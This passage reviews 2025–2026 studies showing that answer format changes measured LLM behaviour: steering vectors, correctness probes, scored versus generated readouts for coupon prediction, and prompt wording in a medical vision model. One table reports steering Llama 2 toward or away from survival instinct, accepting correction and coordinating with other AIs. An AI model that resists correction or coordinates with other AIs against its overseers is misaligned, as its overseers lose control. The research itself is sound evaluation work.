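*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares four ways of building a steering vector, using Llama 2 7B and seven behaviours. One is the average difference described above. Two use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of activations (or of differences between them) varies most. The fourth trains a classifier to separate the two kinds of answer and uses its weights as the vector.

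Im and Li prove that the average difference is the best single vector for moving the activations of one answer close to those of the other, measured by mean squared distance. The proof covers only activations, so they also tested behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, the average difference changed the probability of the target letter the most for all seven behaviours, in both directions.

For free text, they removed the options and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 10 how well each reply matched the target behaviour. The average difference came first for four behaviours and second to the classifier for the other three. The table shows the results with positive steering minus those with negative steering. The multiple-choice columns give percentage points of probability, and the free-text columns give points on GPT-4's scale. ("One-boxing" is one of the two answers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle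 in decision theory.)

| | Multiple choice, average difference | Multiple choice, classifier | Free text, average difference | Free text, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64.3 | 30.5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Accepting correction | 61.4 | 42.3 | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 55.0 | 20.4 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Self-awareness | 50.4 | 22.7 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 39.6 | 8.6 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
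| Wealth seeking | 35.6 | 20.0 | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| One-boxing | 33.2 | 17.2 | 2.66 | 0.09 |

Im and Li conclude that their findings extend to free text. The ranking of methods largely held when measured by the number of behaviours won, but not by average effect, because the classifier moved GPT-4's ratings by 1.65 points and the average difference moved them by 1.09. Effect sizes carried over even less well. Refusal moved the most in multiple choice and hardly at all in free text, while one-boxing did the reverse.

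Some of this mismatch may come from the design. For multiple choice, Im and Li chose the best steering strength for each method and behaviour, but for free text they used the same multiplier throughout, although the methods produce vectors of different lengths. They also built new vectors for free text, from whole written answers instead of letters, so their comparison can show whether a method works in both formats but not whether the same vector has the same effect in both.

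### The same vector in free text

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) kept the vector fixed. Raj built vectors for seven behaviours in each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and used multiple-choice questions to choose the layer and strength. The strength also had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact. In the setting Raj later used for free text, the estimated accuracy loss on each of three benchmarks, including a margin for error, could not exceed 3 percentage points.

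On new multiple-choice questions, steering moved the target option's share of the probability by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Raj then gave the steered models 24 open prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the replies from 0 to 4 without being told which model had written them or whether Raj had steered it.

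| | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as expected. Refusal fell with negative steering but did not rise with positive steering. Hallucination, which here means making things up or accepting a false premise, rose with steering in either direction.

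For refusal, steering may have been able to change the models' answers only slightly. Llama 3.1 declined a prompt about how to avoid paying taxes even without steering. Positive steering could hardly make that refusal more complete, but it could still raise the probability of a "refuse" option, for example from 0.90 to 0.99. Raj does not report how many prompts the models already refused without steering.

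Steering may have increased hallucination by disrupting the models in general. In free text, the vector acts on every token of a long reply, so small errors can build up. The same steering settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by 10 percentage points on average and made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. This general disruption might lead a model to invent more facts whichever direction the vector points, although Raj did not test this explanation directly.

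A change of subject matter is a less likely cause. Raj also applied the hallucination vectors to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and read the answers from the scores of two options. The answers shifted as intended in seven of the eight combinations of model and direction. The vectors thus worked on new subject matter when the model only had to choose between two options.

The free-text results also rest on few prompts and on a grader that nobody checked against people. Raj also dropped 12 of the 288 sets of three replies because at least one reply never ended. Those omissions can't plausibly explain the hallucination result. Negative steering would have matched no steering only if the scores for all five omitted hallucination prompts had fallen from 4 to 0. For refusal, positive steering would have matched no steering if it had raised scores on the seven omitted prompts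 by an average of 1.4 points, which is a large gain but possible.

### Probes across answer formats

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to detect whether the model represents an answer as correct. Its output doesn't depend on the words the model later writes, but it can depend on the answer format, because researchers record the activations while asking for a particular kind of answer.

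In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four models answered questions in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers then asked each model whether its answer was correct and recorded its activations just before it replied. They trained probes on activations from prompts that said "Answer Yes or No" and tested them on prompts that used letters in place of the words.

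They report AUC, which here is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the probe scores the correct answer higher. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC needs no cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect", so a change of format that raises every score equally doesn't affect it.

The probes are logistic classifiers with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Training minimises C × (total prediction loss) + ½ × (sum of squared weights), so a small C means strong regularisation. The table gives the AUC on questions held out of training.

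| C | Yes or no | A means correct | B means correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (strong regularisation) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 1 (weak regularisation) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

With strong regularisation, the probe works almost as well on letters as on yes and no. The reason lies in what the penalty leaves for the probe to use. When the weights w are close to zero, the logistic loss is almost a straight line, and the solution is approximately

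w ≈ C × (n₊n₋ / n) × (m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average activations for the n₊ correct and n₋ incorrect answers, after standardising, and n is the total. The probe then simply measures how far an answer lies along the line between the two averages. Quirks of single examples mostly cancel out.

The probe has thousands of weights and only a few hundred training questions, so with weak regularisation it can fit any detail that separates them, including details found only in yes-or-no prompts. The table supports this explanation. As C rises from 0.0001 to 1, AUC falls by 0.05 on yes-or-no questions but by 0.13 and 0.19 on the two lettered versions. If the probe had only memorised its training questions, all three should have fallen by similar amounts.

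An evaluator who tuned C only on yes-or-no questions could easily choose 0.001, which ties for the best score on those questions, but accuracy on letters has already dropped at that value. For their main experiments, Jang and colleagues avoided tuning and used the difference between the averages as the probe.

Even that probe did worse when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" Its average AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.650. Results on the new question ranged from 0.944 for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems to 0.174 for Qwen2.5-14B on trivia. An AUC of 0.174 means that the probe ranked most pairs backwards. It had apparently learned to detect when the model was about to answer "yes", which now meant that the proposed answer was wrong.

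To correct this, Jang and colleagues recorded the activations for the same input under different instructions and subtracted them. The differences lay mostly in a few directions, typically about eight. If the columns of a matrix E hold those directions, the corrected probe is

w − E Eᵀ w.

They could find E without knowing which answers were correct, but they needed an answer key to train w. The corrected probe had an AUC of 0.802 on the negated question, which they had kept out of this step, compared with 0.805 for a probe trained directly on that question. Reading the model halfway through its layers also avoided the problem, with an AUC of 0.786 for the plain question and 0.783 for the negated one, though this slightly lowered the score on the plain question.

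The researchers also used the probe's direction as a steering vector and measured its effect under three readouts. Each unit of steering raised the logit difference in favour of "correct" by 2.39 when the model answered yes or no, 1.30 when A meant correct and 0.46 when B meant correct. The effect had the same direction each time, but its size varied fivefold. Adding the vector at a later layer made the effect slightly negative when B meant correct.

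### Predictions of what customers did

Customer records let researchers test which of two readouts is more accurate. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026), models predicted whether shoppers would use a coupon or voucher, or how they would respond when a shop stopped selling a product. Most of the models were versions of Qwen3.5-27B further trained on customer data.

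For the direct readout, the prompt asked for exactly YES or NO, and the researchers divided the probability of YES by the combined probability of YES and NO. For the other readout, the model first wrote a rationale of two to four sentences. The researchers then gave it the same request and calculated the score in the same way, so both scores are token probabilities.

The table shows the AUC of each readout, with the direct one first. Here AUC is the probability that a customer who used the offer has a higher score than one who didn't.

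| Further training | Southeast Asian grocery coupons | Online vouchers | US grocery coupons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591, 0.613 | 0.637, 0.612 | 0.786, 0.747 |
| Decisions on many tasks | 0.697, 0.682 | 0.664, 0.580 | – |
| Decisions by invented customers | 0.626, 0.531 | 0.664, 0.519 | – |
| Decisions on the same task | – | – | 0.808, 0.778 |
| Rationales followed by decisions | 0.721, 0.584 | 0.683, 0.558 | 0.790, 0.698 |

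The direct readout did better in 10 of these 11 comparisons. Kraisingkorn and colleagues count 12 of 13 by adding two more. One is the product-removal task, where the model put all 380 customers in the same category when it wrote a rationale, but its direct readout had an AUC of 0.766. The other is GPT-5.5, which doesn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers had it state a number. The AUC was 0.824 when it stated the number before its explanation and 0.810 when it did so after.

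If the 13 comparisons were independent coin tosses, at least 12 would agree only about 0.3% of the time. The comparisons share models and customers, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were independent. For US grocery coupons, however, the researchers calculated a confidence interval for each gap, and every interval excludes zero.

The gap tended to grow with training. It averaged 1.4 AUC points (hundredths) without further training, 7.4 after training on decisions and 11.8 after training on rationales. Kraisingkorn and colleagues suggest that practice at writing rationales makes them more harmful because it teaches the model to give a confident verdict in a fixed layout, which works poorly when the prompt is different. But the largest single gap, 14.5 points, came from a model trained only on decisions, and another such model had a gap of just 1.5.

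The only reversal came from the model without further training, which ranked the Southeast Asian coupon customers 2.2 points better after a rationale. It did worse after a rationale on the other two sets of customers, so the reversal doesn't show that models without further training generally rank better after one.

Writing rationales seems to make the models rely less on useful evidence. A customer's past use of coupons was the best single predictor of future use. For the Southeast Asian coupons, the rank correlation between past use and the rationale-trained model's predictions fell from 0.72 to about 0.31 when the model wrote a rationale, and only 17% of the rationales mentioned past use. In a separate test, inserting an empty rationale hardly changed the AUC, so the harm came from the text of the rationales. Reasoning raised most models' accuracy on MMLU, where it can help work out an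 answer, but in coupon prediction a few plausible sentences about a shopper could replace a statistic that the model would otherwise have used.

### Good rankings with bad probabilities

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. That order is enough for a shop to send coupons to its most promising customers, but to budget for the coupons, the shop also needs calibration. In a calibrated forecast, about 20% of the customers with a predicted probability of 20% use the coupon.

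The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 if customer i used the coupon and 0 if not. Lower is better. The score reflects calibration as well as how well the forecasts separate users from non-users. The next table covers the model trained on many tasks and 2,000 customers, of whom 19.9% used their coupon. It adds a third readout, in which the model states a probability before giving any verdict.

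| | AUC | Brier score | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.697 | 0.469 | 75.9% |
| After a rationale | 0.682 | 0.219 | 21.3% |
| Stated probability | 0.689 | 0.149 | 22.2% |

The direct readout ranks customers slightly better than the other readouts, but its probabilities are by far the least accurate. Predicting 19.9% for every customer would give a Brier score of 0.199 × 0.801 = 0.159, which is better than the scores of both the direct readout and the readout after a rationale. The stated probabilities score slightly better than this baseline.

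The direct readout's main fault is that its predictions are on average 56 percentage points too high. Subtracting 0.56 from every prediction corrects this without changing the ranking, and lowers the Brier score to 0.469 − 0.56² = 0.155, almost as good as that of the stated probabilities. A shop with records of past campaigns could make such a correction and keep the direct readout's better ranking.

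Asking for a stated probability does not always improve predictions. For the model trained on the US coupon task, the direct readout already had a Brier score of 0.104, and asking for a stated probability lowered the AUC by 4.6 points. In the product-removal task, even the best language-model readout had an AUC of 0.766, well below the 0.838 of a standard statistical method using decision trees.

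### Three tissue types or nine

Asking for probabilities can also change which answer a model puts first. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026), the medical model MedGemma-27b-it classified microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types. One prompt asked for the three most likely types in order, with probabilities, and another asked for a probability for each of the nine. For both prompts, the researchers took the type with the highest probability as the model's answer and compared it with the dataset's label.

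Accuracy with the top-three prompt was 38.2% on 10,004 images and 42.2% on 7,180 images from another clinical site. With the nine-type prompt, it was 22.2% and 27.2%, where guessing would give 11.1%. On images where both prompts produced usable probabilities, accuracy was 14.8 and 13.4 percentage points lower with the nine-type prompt.

The prompts differed in the number of types, and the nine-type prompt also told the model not to add commentary, reasoning or a chosen answer. Sinhal and colleagues therefore tested a version that asked for all nine probabilities without this ban. They used 1,800 images from each set, with equal numbers of each type, and allowed long replies to both nine-type prompts. Accuracy in the table covers only usable replies.

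| | Accuracy, main set | Accuracy, other site | Usable replies | Average reply length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | 38.7% | 39.5% | about 99% | 37 tokens |
| All nine, with the ban | 17.8% | 19.6% | 93–95% | 86 tokens |
| All nine, without the ban | 38.2% | 39.9% | 86% | 470–480 tokens |

Removing the ban restored about 19 percentage points of accuracy on both sets. Without the ban in either prompt, asking for nine types instead of three had no detectable effect on accuracy, although a loss of up to 3 points on the main set and 5 on the other remains possible. Asking for all nine produced fewer usable replies. If unusable replies count as errors, the top-three prompt is more accurate by about 5 points.

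With the ban, the model almost stopped distinguishing between the images. It gave the same tissue type for about 80% of them and never chose two of the nine types. On 7% to 8% of the full sets, it listed all nine types and gave each a probability of zero. Sinhal and colleagues can't say which part of the ban caused this, because they removed all three parts together. The much longer replies without the ban suggest that the model needed room to reason, but testing this would require a prompt that allows reasoning and still forbids a chosen answer.

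A loss this large also seems to be specific to MedGemma. Changing from the top-three prompt to the nine-type prompt with the ban lowered MedGemma's accuracy by about 21 points, but lowered that of three other models by only 2 to 5 points on the same images. One of them, Mistral Small 3.1, was almost exactly as accurate as MedGemma with the top-three prompt, so a model's general skill at the task doesn't predict how much the wording will lower its accuracy.
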